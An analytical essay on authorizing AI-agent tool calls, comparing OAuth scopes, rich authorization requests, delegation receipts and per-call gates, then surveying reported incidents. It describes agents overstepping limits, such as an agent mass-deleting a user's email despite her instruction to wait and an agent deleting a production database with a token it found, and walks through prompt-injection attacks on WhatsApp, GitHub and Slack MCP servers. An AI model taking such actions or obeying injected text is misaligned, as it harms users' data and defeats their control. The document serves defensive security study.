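In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that OAuth permissions can't be narrow enough. They call a tool such as `transfer` an operator, its arguments operands, and the two together, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob, an operation. Scopes cover operators, so a customer who wants to pay Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers in general or give up the task. The bank can't tell from her approval how much she meant to pay, to whom, or that one transfer was enough.

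They also simulated calls that kept the operator but changed the recipient or the amount, and all of them passed the scope check. This result follows from the definition of a scope, so the simulation illustrates the argument more than it supports it.

Sharma and colleagues object to defining finer scopes, such as `transfer_up_to_500`, because operands have many dimensions. The number of scopes quickly becomes unmanageable. If a customer has 3 accounts and 40 payees, and the bank divides amounts up to $500 into 10 bands of $50, one scope for every combination makes 3 × 40 × 10 = 1,200 scopes. These bands are still too coarse, because the one that contains $100 also contains $60. Fixing the amount to the cent replaces the 10 bands with 50,000 values and brings the total to 6 million. In general, if the arguments can take n₁, n₂, … nₖ values, exact permissions require n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ scopes.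 No practical list could cover every possible email body.

A bank could avoid the multiplication by defining a separate scope for each account, each payee and each band, for a total of 3 + 40 + 10 = 53. But separate scopes don't record which values belong together. If the customer wants to pay Bob $100 and Carol $20, her token must list both payees and allow payments of up to $100, so the agent can send Carol $100.

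A better reply is that the bank could issue a permission when the customer asks for it, with the payee and amount filled in, so it doesn't need a list. The multiplication argument doesn't apply to such permissions, though it is decisive against the fixed lists of scopes that consent screens normally present.

### Values that nobody knows yet

Timing is a problem for those too. Another task in Sharma and colleagues' paper is to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". The customer approves the connection before the agent has looked up the balance. If the balance turns out to be $400, the correct amount is $100, but no one could have written that figure into the permission beforehand. Similarly, the worker's assistant needs its token to read the invoices, and only then can it work out the total that belongs in the message.

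Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that the agent's choice of action may be as unpredictable as the values. A token's contents are fixed once the authorization server issues it, but an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in a scope. They regard a complete list of permitted actions as infeasible and prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, for instance by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. They would also attach conditions that the system checks when the agent makes a request. In one example, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it is operating inside the company network.

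Limits like these reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't distinguish between the three calls in the mailbox example, because the assistant is inside the network and working in the right mailbox each time.

The argument from missing values is limited because the customer knows the rule for calculating the amount, even though she doesn't know the amount in advance. A grant could contain the rule, a quarter of the Citi balance, and the bank could apply it later if it had a trustworthy report of the balance. Sharma and colleagues' own proposal, PAuth, in which each server derives the expected call from the user's task, relies on this. So people can decide in advance what will count as a correct call, but whether a particular call is correct depends on facts that turn up later. Something has to compare the call with the rule once those facts are known, and that comparison is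 a per-call check.

The exception is a grant that covers a single call whose arguments are all visible. Sharma and colleagues mention earlier work by Roesner and colleagues in which a user drags a file onto an upload control, and the system treats the gesture as permission for that upload only. Granting the permission and approving the call are then one decision.

### A $500 cap and a $100 task

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish standing limits on an agent from authority to carry out a particular task, which can both be called "permission." If an administrator caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction and a user tells it to pay $100, the agent isn't entitled to pay $499 just because that is under the cap. They call standing limits access control and reserve "authorization" for authority over a particular task, a narrower usage than in most of the literature.

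They compare task authority to an escrow company's authority in a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company may then make any payment the contract calls for, such as the inspection fee if the inspection goes well, without asking her about each one. After closing, it can't wire any more of her money, because the contract calls for no further payments.

A standing limit is still worth having because enforcing it requires no understanding of the task, so it works even when the agent or the host has misunderstood the task completely. But how much it protects depends on what is being limited. A cap of $500 per transaction, for example, permits ten payments of $499, or $4,990 in all.

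For some tasks the two kinds of rule coincide. Somebody who asks for a good office chair for up to $500 has authorised a payment of $499. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous and treat vagueness as a separate problem, arguing that OAuth grants the whole `transfer` permission however clearly the user speaks. This criticism of OAuth is correct, but people also ask assistants to deal with their inbox, which doesn't imply a definite set of messages. For such requests, a standing limit may be the only rule anyone can state in advance.

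### Rich Authorization Requests and token exchange

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published as RFC 9396 in 2023, lets a client include specific values in the permission it requests. It introduced the `authorization_details` field that an ID-JAG can carry. A client can ask for permission to pay $100 to Bob instead of permission to make transfers, and a bank that enforces the details will refuse a payment of $499 or a payment to anyone else. In the mailbox example, a token limited to the colleague's address would keep the invoices inside the company. This answers the complaint about operators in cases where the client knows the values when it requests permission.

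When the client doesn't know them, it has to wait until the agent has worked them out and then request a new token for that call. Sharma and colleagues object that this amounts to asking the user to confirm every step, and that people who get many such requests turn on automatic approval. The second claim is about how people behave, so theory can't settle it.

Another difficulty is that the client fills in the details of the request using whatever the model has produced. If the model has already read the injected invoice, the request will contain the outside address. If the model has confused two colleagues, the request will contain the namesake's address. The worker might notice the wrong recipient if a consent screen showed it to her, but under EMA she sees no consent screen.

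On Monday, the worker asks her assistant to forward the week's invoices to an outside bookkeeper, and it does. On Tuesday, she asks only for the total, but an invoice contains an instruction to forward everything to the same address, perhaps because a thief has taken over the bookkeeper's account. If the assistant follows that instruction, the tool, recipient, attached files and token are all the same as on Monday. A mechanism that examines only those things must allow both calls or block both, and either way it will be wrong about one of them. Distinguishing the two calls requires information about what the worker asked for or which text led to the call, and narrowing the permission further provides neither.

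Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a service trade one token for another that can show that one party is acting on behalf of a second. This is useful when an assistant passes work to other agents, and two recent drafts build on it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim that lists each handover in a form that others can verify, so that a sub-agent can't acquire more privilege than the agent above it had. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026) would let a recipient validate the earlier steps without relying solely on whoever issued the latest token.

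With records like these, the mail service could confirm that a finance agent sent the request on behalf of the main assistant, which was acting for the worker. All of that is true on both Monday and Tuesday. The thief isn't in the chain, because he never held a token and nobody delegated anything to him. He only wrote text that the assistant read. "Provenance" in these drafts means the history of the authority, whereas Surapani and colleagues' provenance graph would have to contain the history of the content.

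### Signed delegation receipts

*Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing information. Before an agent does anything, the user signs a receipt that states which actions are permitted and forbidden and during what time window. The receipt also includes a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The receipt goes into a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a verifier checks every action against the receipt. The June 2026 version has fifteen conditions, several of them optional.

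In *Individual Submission*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Nelson describes the document as an individual submission, so it doesn't have the standing of an IETF standard. Nelson's company, Authproof, has an early prototype and offers a hosted service.

The receipt mainly protects the user against the operator. Nelson (2026) argues in the May version of *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* that token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests both rely on the operator being honest, since the operator controls the OAuth grant that is supposed to represent the user's wishes. If the maker of the worker's assistant quietly changed its standing instructions after she signed, the hash would no longer match and the verifier would refuse the next action, a protection that neither RFC offers.

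Nelson's draft requires each permitted action to be a structured pair of a resource and an operation. It excludes natural language because a phrase like "manage email" has no definite meaning that software can enforce. The draft acknowledges that this leaves a "semantic gap" between what the user permits and what the user intends. Somebody who authorises writing to a calendar may not have meant to authorise deleting every event in it.

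The draft also discusses a case much like the forwarded invoices: a receipt permits `send_email`, and a poisoned document contains an instruction to email an attacker. Nelson proposes a list of trusted sources, such as the user or a verified tool. Each action can carry a label for the source of its instruction, and the verifier rejects any action whose source is not on the list. Of the proposals to extend delegation, this one most directly addresses who prompted the call.

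It has two weaknesses, though. The list and the label are both optional, and the verification rules apply the test only if both are present, so an action with no label passes. An implementation could fix this by requiring labels. The harder problem is producing a correct label, because the software that writes it would have to know which of the texts given to the model led to the call. The software can't distrust every action influenced by untrusted text, because legitimate actions can also depend on it. The total in the message the worker wanted, for example, comes from invoices that strangers wrote. The software has to distinguish between using a number from a document and following an instruction in it.

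Nelson acknowledges that a receipt signed before the session can't detect an injection during it, and therefore adds a risk score for each action. With the default settings, an action needs the user's approval at 40 points, and the verifier blocks it at 70. In the mailbox example, these settings give 15 points to a first message to a new outside domain. If the scan finds a credit card number in the invoices, that adds 35, and sending sensitive data outside adds another 30, so the total is 80 and the verifier blocks the message. If the scan recognises the injected sentence, which is still in the forwarded invoice, the score is at least 55 and the worker has to approve the message. If the scan recognises nothing, the score stays at 15 and the invoices go out. The message to the namesake scores nothing on any of these items.

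The verifier also keeps a trust score for the session, which starts at 100 and triggers closer scrutiny below 30. A detected injection has a severity of 0.8, and by default the verifier subtracts 0.8 points for each one. It could therefore detect 87 injections without the session's status changing. Implementers can choose other values, and the score for an individual action reacts much faster, but these defaults don't appear to have been tested. Whatever the values, the scoring happens at the time of the call, so the signed receipt has become one input to a per-call check.

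### When another program answers the call

Everything so far assumes that the service behind the call is the one the user or her employer approved. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) question this in *ACLE-MCP*. Their example is an agent that is allowed to update support ticket T-17. The host picks the right tool and arguments and holds a valid token. Before the call reaches the code that executes it, the provider rolls its software back to a version with a known vulnerability, or routes the request through an undeclared proxy. OAuth has established that the client may use the service at this address, and this remains true even though what runs there has changed.

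Their remedy is a gate at the provider, immediately before the tool's own code, which admits a call only under this condition:

Allow(Eₜ) ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload(wid, s, τ, ρ) ∧ WithinBounds(Eₜ, Iₜ)

Eₜ is what the provider is about to execute at time t. The arrow means that a call may run only if all three parts on the right hold. OAuthOK is the ordinary token check. FreshWorkload requires that the program about to run, wid, is the expected one, that its state s meets a minimum standard ρ, and that the evidence for this, collected at time τ, is recent enough. WithinBounds requires the execution to stay inside Iₜ, the limits the host sets on the tool, the object, the permitted arguments, any further services the call may reach and the side effects it may have. A short-lived permission called a lease carries these terms to the gate.

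Ding and colleagues tested five arrangements on four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of misuse, such as running the wrong tool or reusing authority from an earlier step. They repeated each scenario ten times. All the harmless tasks succeeded under every arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it checks | Kinds of misuse blocked | Time within which 95% of normal requests finished |
|---|---|---|---|
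| OAuth only | the token | 0 of 6 | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation on connection | also the provider's software, once | 0 of 6 | 17.30 ms |
| Stateful least privilege | tool, arguments, order of steps, declared onward services | 5 of 6 | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | a short-lived permission with limits on the request | 4 of 6 | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | all parts of the condition | 6 of 6 | 15.34 ms |

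Most of the improvement comes from checking the request itself. Stateful least privilege blocks five of the six without inspecting the provider's software. Ding and colleagues found the full design 25.7% slower than OAuth alone, but two arrangements that perform more checks than OAuth alone were faster than it, so differences of about a millisecond are probably noise.

Another test by Ding and colleagues bears on Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results. They varied how old the evidence about the provider's software could be, and attacked between check and use. The gate blocked every attack when the limit was 50 milliseconds, 60% when it was 500 milliseconds, and none when it was 5 seconds. The figures depend on delays built into the experiment, and the team simulated both the inspection of the software and the sender's proof of identity on one machine. They claim only that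 the design is feasible. Still, an access token may last an hour or a day, far longer than the five seconds at which the gate blocked nothing.

Ding and colleagues exclude prompt injection and bad planning by the host from ACLE-MCP's scope, and state that their condition doesn't infer the user's intent. This matters a lot because the host draws the boundary Iₜ around the call the model has selected. If instructions injected into an invoice have led the model to choose an outside address, that address falls inside the boundary, and the gate will ensure that the genuine, up-to-date mail server delivers the invoices to it.

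### When a permitted call returns new authority

A call can also do what the user wanted and still leave the agent with powers that nobody approved. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) study calls that return something an agent can use afterwards, such as a login credential, a cloud computer or another agent. In their main example, a task allows the agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The payment, order and delivery receipt are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

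Spending limits don't capture the problem. In a second example, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers, at no cost, where the task permits one. In a third, the provider refunds a purchase, but the credential that came with it still works.

Zhu and Wang prove that no monitor restricted to the transaction can solve this. If two purchases leave identical records, but one returns a read-only machine and the other an administrator's, a monitor with access only to the records must treat them alike. The same reasoning applied to Monday's and Tuesday's invoices, except that the missing fact is now the result of the call rather than the reason for it. Even a check with complete information about the worker's request would approve the purchase, because she did ask for it.

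They therefore propose authorising twice. The system first approves the purchase, then quarantines the new resource and uses the provider's own records to establish what it can do. It then decides whether the agent may use the resource, given everything else the agent already holds. This second decision allows rules about combinations, such as letting an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. Separate limits on each resource can't enforce such a rule, much as separate scopes for payees and amounts can't stop Carol from receiving Bob's $100.

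Narrower permissions already close part of the gap. Zhu and Wang note that Amazon's cloud service separates permission to start a machine from permission to attach a particular role to it, and that Google's has a similar rule. An administrator who withholds the second permission prevents the surprise in their main example. Such rules apply to only one provider and one type of resource, and they don't address the free workers or the refunded credential.

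Under stated assumptions, Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including that a retry after a crash can't activate a resource twice. They also tested their rules on recorded sequences of events for five types of resource. The rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another trial, they connected MCP calls to Docker, which runs software in containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results show that the implementation follows the rules, but not how often agents pick up excess authority in practice.

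The proofs also assume that every purchase, every returned resource and every later use passes through a broker the agent can't bypass. This again requires complete mediation, on a larger scale than a mail server's token check, and existing systems don't provide the information the broker would need. Zhu and Wang audited five external sources, divided into 32 units, and found that no unit by itself supplied everything needed to decide whether an agent may use what it has just acquired.

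## Reported cases of unauthorised actions made with valid access

The mailbox and the bank transfers discussed so far are invented examples. Since early 2025, researchers have produced similar actions in real products, and several people have lost data to agents with working credentials. The cases fall into five kinds:

1. An agent uses a permitted tool on the wrong recipient, amount or target.
2. An agent deletes something, or does something else that is hard to undo, although nobody asked for it and no attacker took part.
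3. An agent makes permitted reads and permitted writes that together move private data outside.
4. An agent shows an answer to people who lack the rights it used to find that answer.
5. A tool starts to behave differently after somebody has approved it.

Some cases belong to two kinds. Those below are accidents or researchers' demonstrations, not confirmed attacks in the wild. Stolen tokens, missing authentication and sandbox escapes are different failures because they involve access that nobody granted. A working check on credentials or isolation would have prevented that access. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) concerns a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted requests to send messages without authenticating the requester.

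### The right tool with the wrong recipient or target

In April 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could redirect another person's WhatsApp messages. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two experiments. In the simpler one, the user has connected an agent to an MCP server that can read and send WhatsApp messages, and the attacker needs only the user's phone number. The attacker sends the user a message containing an injected instruction, which the agent reads while listing recent chats. When the agent later sends a message for the user, it replaces the recipient's number with the attacker's and adds a list of the user's contacts.

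The researchers tried this with the code editor Cursor and obtained the contacts. This attack was slightly harder than planting the instruction in a tool's description. They suggest that models may have learned during training to treat tool output as less authoritative than tool descriptions.

The host held both the user's request and the altered number, so it had the information to refuse the call. Cursor and Claude Desktop ask the user to confirm each call by default. But the dialog in Invariant's screenshot identifies the recipient only by phone number, which few people could match to a contact from memory, and it hides most of the message beyond the edge of the window. Invariant advises users to be careful about connecting untrusted servers, which doesn't help when the server is genuine and the instruction arrives as an ordinary message. Showing the contact's name and the full message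 in the dialog would be a more useful fix.

According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database in July 2026 after mistaking a developer's production environment for the test environment. The Russian title quotes the agent's report, "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov uses the case to show the consequences of unlimited rights.

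The database could not determine which environment the agent was supposed to be working in. A hook in the host could have compared the target with a list of production systems. A simpler fix would be a credential restricted to the test environment, which in this case could have replaced a per-call check.

The evidence for wrong amounts is weaker. Chawla cites a hypothetical case from the security company F5 in which criminals use prompt injection to make a bank's chatbot start unauthorised transactions.

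### Deletions nobody asked for

Lists of agent failures have mostly assumed an attacker. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, by Cyera, which sells data security, criticises a threat guide from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures for this. All seven failure modes that Microsoft added in 2026 involve an attacker. But a newer OWASP list has an entry for agents whose behaviour drifts without an attacker.

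In 2026, OpenClaw, an AI assistant running on Summer Yue's own computer, began deleting her email in bulk without her approval. Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had given it access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, telling it "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot of the chat shows that she wrote to it four times between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI security, reproduced her posts about it on 23 February.

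Yue attributes the failure to compaction, in which the host replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once. Her instructions had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her condition.

The commands in the screenshot call a program named `gog`. According to gogcli's documentation, this program signs in to Google through OAuth and refreshes its tokens, so one sign-in lasts indefinitely. The agent therefore probably held an OAuth grant that let it modify the mailbox. The program already had a read-only option in January 2026, and a later version of the documentation adds an option that permits reading and sending but no changes to the mailbox. Yue had only asked for suggestions, so a read-only token would have been enough and would have prevented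 the deletions. She would have needed a broader token only after approving the list.

The mail provider received valid requests but not Yue's instruction. The host kept that instruction only in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. A hook that held every deletion for confirmation would have enforced it regardless of what the model's context contained. The commands moved messages to the trash, so Yue could probably restore them. Krebs on Security (2026) and Fortune (2026) also covered the case, but both quote her posts, so neither independently confirms it.

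Two months later, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy for testing changes. According to The Daily WTF, it ran into a credential problem and decided to delete and recreate a storage volume. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

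Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid for everything in the customer's Railway account, and the API carried out the deletion immediately. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, though Railway later recovered all the data.

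PocketOS's founder said he had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab largely concedes this. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but its process for creating tokens didn't make clear which type to choose.

This case is borderline because nobody gave the agent that token for this task. It fits better here than among the stolen-credential cases, since the token belonged to the customer and was on the customer's machine, and no outsider used it. But it was an API token, so OAuth was not involved.

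Neither side had all the information needed to refuse the call. The host had access to the task, which concerned staging, but had only an identifier for the volume. Railway could look up where the volume belonged but had no access to the task. Railway's fix avoids the problem by making every deletion through the API also wait 48 hours, a change Tom's Hardware reported when the data was restored. A delay works well for deletions and requires no judgement about whether a call should run, but it does little for a leak once somebody has read the data.

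Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server instead of the API. Users sign in through a browser, choose which projects the client may access, and get short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. These are improvements, but he goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The list keeps the agent away from other endpoints, but the agent can still use a listed tool at the wrong moment.

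Two other deletions went through local file access, where neither OAuth nor EMA applies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an August 2026 case in which Claude tested whether a cleanup script would spare a developer's home directory. The test correctly marked the directory as dangerous to delete, but the step that cleaned up after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of his data from other records. In the September case in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer had told an agent to work on copies, but the copies contained folders that pointed back to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. In both cases, a cleanup routine caused the harm while it was running, so a check on the tool call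 would have had to predict the deletion from the code and the state of the disk.

### Private data that leaves in permitted steps

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, demonstrates an attack through GitHub, where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. A user has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, which gives the agent access to all the user's repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the attacker files one containing instructions for the agent. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, it follows those instructions, reads the private repositories and opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one. In the researchers' test account, the pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the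 user's salary.

The user had the right to do each of these things. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind the leak a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

Invariant's main fix is a rule that refuses any call naming a different repository or owner from an earlier call in the same session. The rule requires no information about the user's purpose, but it blocks legitimate work, such as copying a correction from one repository to another. Because it covers only repository calls, it wouldn't stop an agent from reading private code and sending it by email.

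Invariant's argument that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by patching its server is a little too strong. GitHub's server receives both the read and the write, so it could apply the same rule if it kept a record of each session. But it can't tell a leak from a legitimate task involving two repositories without the user's request, which the host has. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully, but the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow".

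A token for the public repository alone would also have prevented the leak. The NSA includes this case among its real-world examples and blames the blanket access that users give the GitHub server. It also attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but the tools in Invariant's demonstration were genuine. An organisation that followed the NSA's description might vet its tools thoroughly and still be exposed to the same attack.

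Chawla reports that in mid-2026 researchers used GitHub comments, issues and pull-request titles to hijack Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent and extract secrets from automated build systems. He says Anthropic responded by disallowing one tool, `ps`, which lists running programs.

Slack's link previews can leak private data because Slack contacts the linked site to prepare them. If the web address contains private data, the site's owner receives it without anyone clicking. In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrates this with Anthropic's MCP server for Slack. A user asks Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary to the team. An instruction injected into the document leads the agent to read the latest message in another channel and put it in a link, and Rehberger's web server receives the message. He also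 illustrates an attack in which Claude Code leaks a secret key from a developer's settings file.

Rehberger's attack works even when the server has permission to post in only one private channel, where a user might reasonably let the agent post unsupervised. The permission limits only where the agent posts, and Slack contacts the outside site whichever channel the link is in.

The MCP server could have prevented this without knowing the user's task, by switching off previews for every message it posts, which Rehberger's proposed patch does in two lines. He reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later, though he doesn't know whether the events are connected. Archived servers get no security fixes, but people were still downloading this one more than 14,000 times a week.

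A later account, Kolhe's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (2026), makes the case sound worse. It dates the case to July 2025, calls it critical and says the agent was "operating with admin OAuth permissions". The public record came out that month, on 2 July according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025). VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* scores the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while Rehberger scored it 7.5, which counts as high. His advisory mentions no administrator permissions, and the attack doesn't require them.

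Kolhe, who works for Okta, also summarises two leaks from commercial assistants. In EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, an email with hidden instructions led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put data from the recipient's files into an outgoing web address, even if the recipient never opened the email. Microsoft deployed a fix. In ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found in September 2025, the instructions arrived through a customer enquiry form. When an employee later asked Salesforce's Agentforce about that enquiry, the agent sent customer records to an outside domain.

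Kolhe's own details suggest that both systems checked the destination, although he concludes that neither did. EchoLeak got around a Content Security Policy, a browser rule that restricts which sites a page may contact. In ForcedLeak, the domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired and the researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce's check was in the right place and had the right information about the destination, but its list was out of date.

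Data can also leave a company through permitted steps, without an attacker. An article published by O'Reilly describes a hypothetical agent that is allowed to read revenue figures and passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. Each agent stays within its own task. Only a check that follows the figures from one agent to the next could detect that they are leaving the company.

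### Answers in front of the wrong readers

When an agent answers in a shared channel, some readers may have fewer access rights than the person whose credentials it used. Kolhe takes his example from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer (CFO) sets up an agent in a Slack channel with her own credentials. The agent can read everything the CFO can, so when a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, it reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

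This scenario is hypothetical, and none of the real cases Kolhe cites documents it. BodySnatcher, a flaw in ServiceNow's platform that let attackers impersonate users, is an authentication failure. In the other cases (the Slack previews, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak), the data went to an outside attacker instead of to colleagues. The closest thing to a demonstration is a side effect of Rehberger's Slack test, in which the agent took a message from one channel and posted it, inside a link, in another. Anyone in the second channel could read it, even if they didn't belong to the first.

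No single system in the CFO scenario has enough information to refuse the request. Slack has a list of the channel's members but no record of who may see salaries. The finance system has that record but receives only the CFO's credential. Kolhe proposes a separate authorization service that would combine the two sets of information before the agent retrieves anything, and limit the agent to documents that every member of the channel may read. If the CFO may read the budget and the salary schedule, but the analyst may read only the budget, the agent could retrieve only the budget. Okta published the same article with a section on its own products for this purpose.

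Under the proposal, the salaries never reach the model, so no filter has to recognise them in its answer. But in a channel with hundreds of members, there may be few documents that all of them can read, and the CFO couldn't use the agent there for much of her own work. Channel membership also changes, so somebody who joins next week may be able to read answers the agent gave to last week's members.

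### Tools that change after approval

In Invariant's other WhatsApp experiment, the user connects the agent to an attacker's MCP server as well as the WhatsApp server. The attacker's server offers a fact-of-the-day tool with a harmless description, and the user approves it. The second time the server starts, it supplies a new description with instructions for the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker and include the user's chat history.

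The agent doesn't have to call the attacker's tool. The model reads the descriptions of all available tools, so a description from one server can change how the model uses another server. In the test, this exposed the user's WhatsApp history. Invariant notes that isolating the attacker's server wouldn't have helped, because the attack relies only on the model following instructions.

The host is well placed to catch the change because it receives both descriptions. It could keep a fingerprint of the approved text and ask the user again when the text changes. At the time, some hosts showed users the first description but didn't tell them about later changes. A fingerprint wouldn't detect new code behind an unchanged description. That problem is closer to the one Ding and colleagues' gate addresses at the provider.

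In this attack, Cursor still asked for confirmation before sending the message, but the user could approve it without noticing what was in it. The NSA's statement that the attack exposed messages "without user notice or approval" is therefore not quite right.

The NSA also describes a related problem with hosts that look up tools by name in both public registries and local modules. An attacker can publish a tool with the same name as a trusted one and have the host load it instead. The attacker's code then runs under a name the user has approved. Using a unique identifier for each tool would avoid the confusion.

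The NSA's remaining examples are less relevant to the pre-execution gap. In one, agents treat the output of earlier agents as instructions, which can spread an injection and lead to several kinds of unauthorised action. In another, open-source agents ran arbitrary commands because they didn't clean the arguments they received. The last is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Ordinary input validation would have prevented both software flaws.

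### What EMA would have changed

Chawla argues that attackers in prompt-injection cases use capabilities the agent already has, so central approval of connections wouldn't stop them. Most of the cases support him, but some depended on a connection that an administrator might have refused.

| Case | How the agent got access | Likely effect of EMA |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, injected message | a genuine MCP server | None, if the employer had approved the server |
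| WhatsApp, changed description | a genuine server and an attacker's server | Could have kept out the attacker's server |
| GitHub | an MCP server with access to the user's repositories | Could have kept personal repositories out, but not the company's private ones |
| Slack previews | an MCP server that Anthropic no longer maintains | Could have kept out that server, but not the same flaw in an approved one |
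| Yue's inbox | a command-line program, probably with an OAuth token | None, because no MCP connection was involved |
| PocketOS | an API token in a file | None, because the token already existed |
| CFO's agent (hypothetical) | the CFO's credentials | None, because the policy would approve the CFO |

Administrator approval helps most clearly in the case of the attacker's server. An employee might install a fact-of-the-day tool without much thought, but an administrator has less reason to approve one for the whole company. This protection works only if the host refuses servers that aren't on the company's list, and it doesn't cover what a server does after it is approved.

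EMA would have limited the agent in Invariant's GitHub demonstration to a company account. The agent then couldn't have reached the user's personal projects and salary, but it could still have copied the company's private code into a public pull request.

### Limits of the evidence

People report agent failures that are dramatic, embarrassing or useful for selling something. A message sent to the wrong colleague rarely makes the news, even if such mistakes are much more common than deleted databases. Invariant, Okta, Cyera and Arcade.dev all sell products for the problems they describe, which may influence the cases they select.

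The cause of an incident can be disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, relays a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had deleted a finished season from a production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". The story of the 48,218 files is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

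Incident databases have similar problems. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts Yue's loss at hundreds of emails, but the figure comes from an AI-generated summary. The AI Incident Database lists Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration alongside reports of actual harm, so anyone counting its reports would include a laboratory test as an incident.

The largest count comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 in which agents had harmed organisations. In 188 of these (55%), there was no outside attacker, which is good reason to take accidents as seriously as prompt injection. But in a shorter post, Cyera describes the same 188 as cases that "hit production", which is a different criterion. The total also covers more than misuse of valid access,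 because Cyera's categories include sandbox escape and privilege escalation.

None of these numbers is a failure rate. Dividing 344 by 7,200 gives about 5%, but that is the share of collected reports that met Cyera's criteria, and it would change if Cyera collected reports differently. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of tool calls that agents made over the same period.

Reports also often leave out the type of credential. An agent's "access" to a database could mean an OAuth token, an API key or a password in a local file. Shorter token lifetimes or narrower scopes might help with an OAuth token but wouldn't affect a password, so the public cases can't show how much of the harm better delegation standards would prevent.

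## Measurements of deployed agents: permissions held and calls reviewed

Counts from real systems show better than incident reports how much connected agents can do, how often anyone reviews a call before it runs, and whether an organisation can reconstruct the call later. Most of the detailed data are about programmers and their tools, and may not apply to an office worker with a mail assistant.

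### Tools that act

The count of 177,436 public MCP tools that Surapani and colleagues cite comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected the tools from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. A language model sorted them by what they do, and human experts agreed with 81% of the labels they checked.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
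|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | working through a research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

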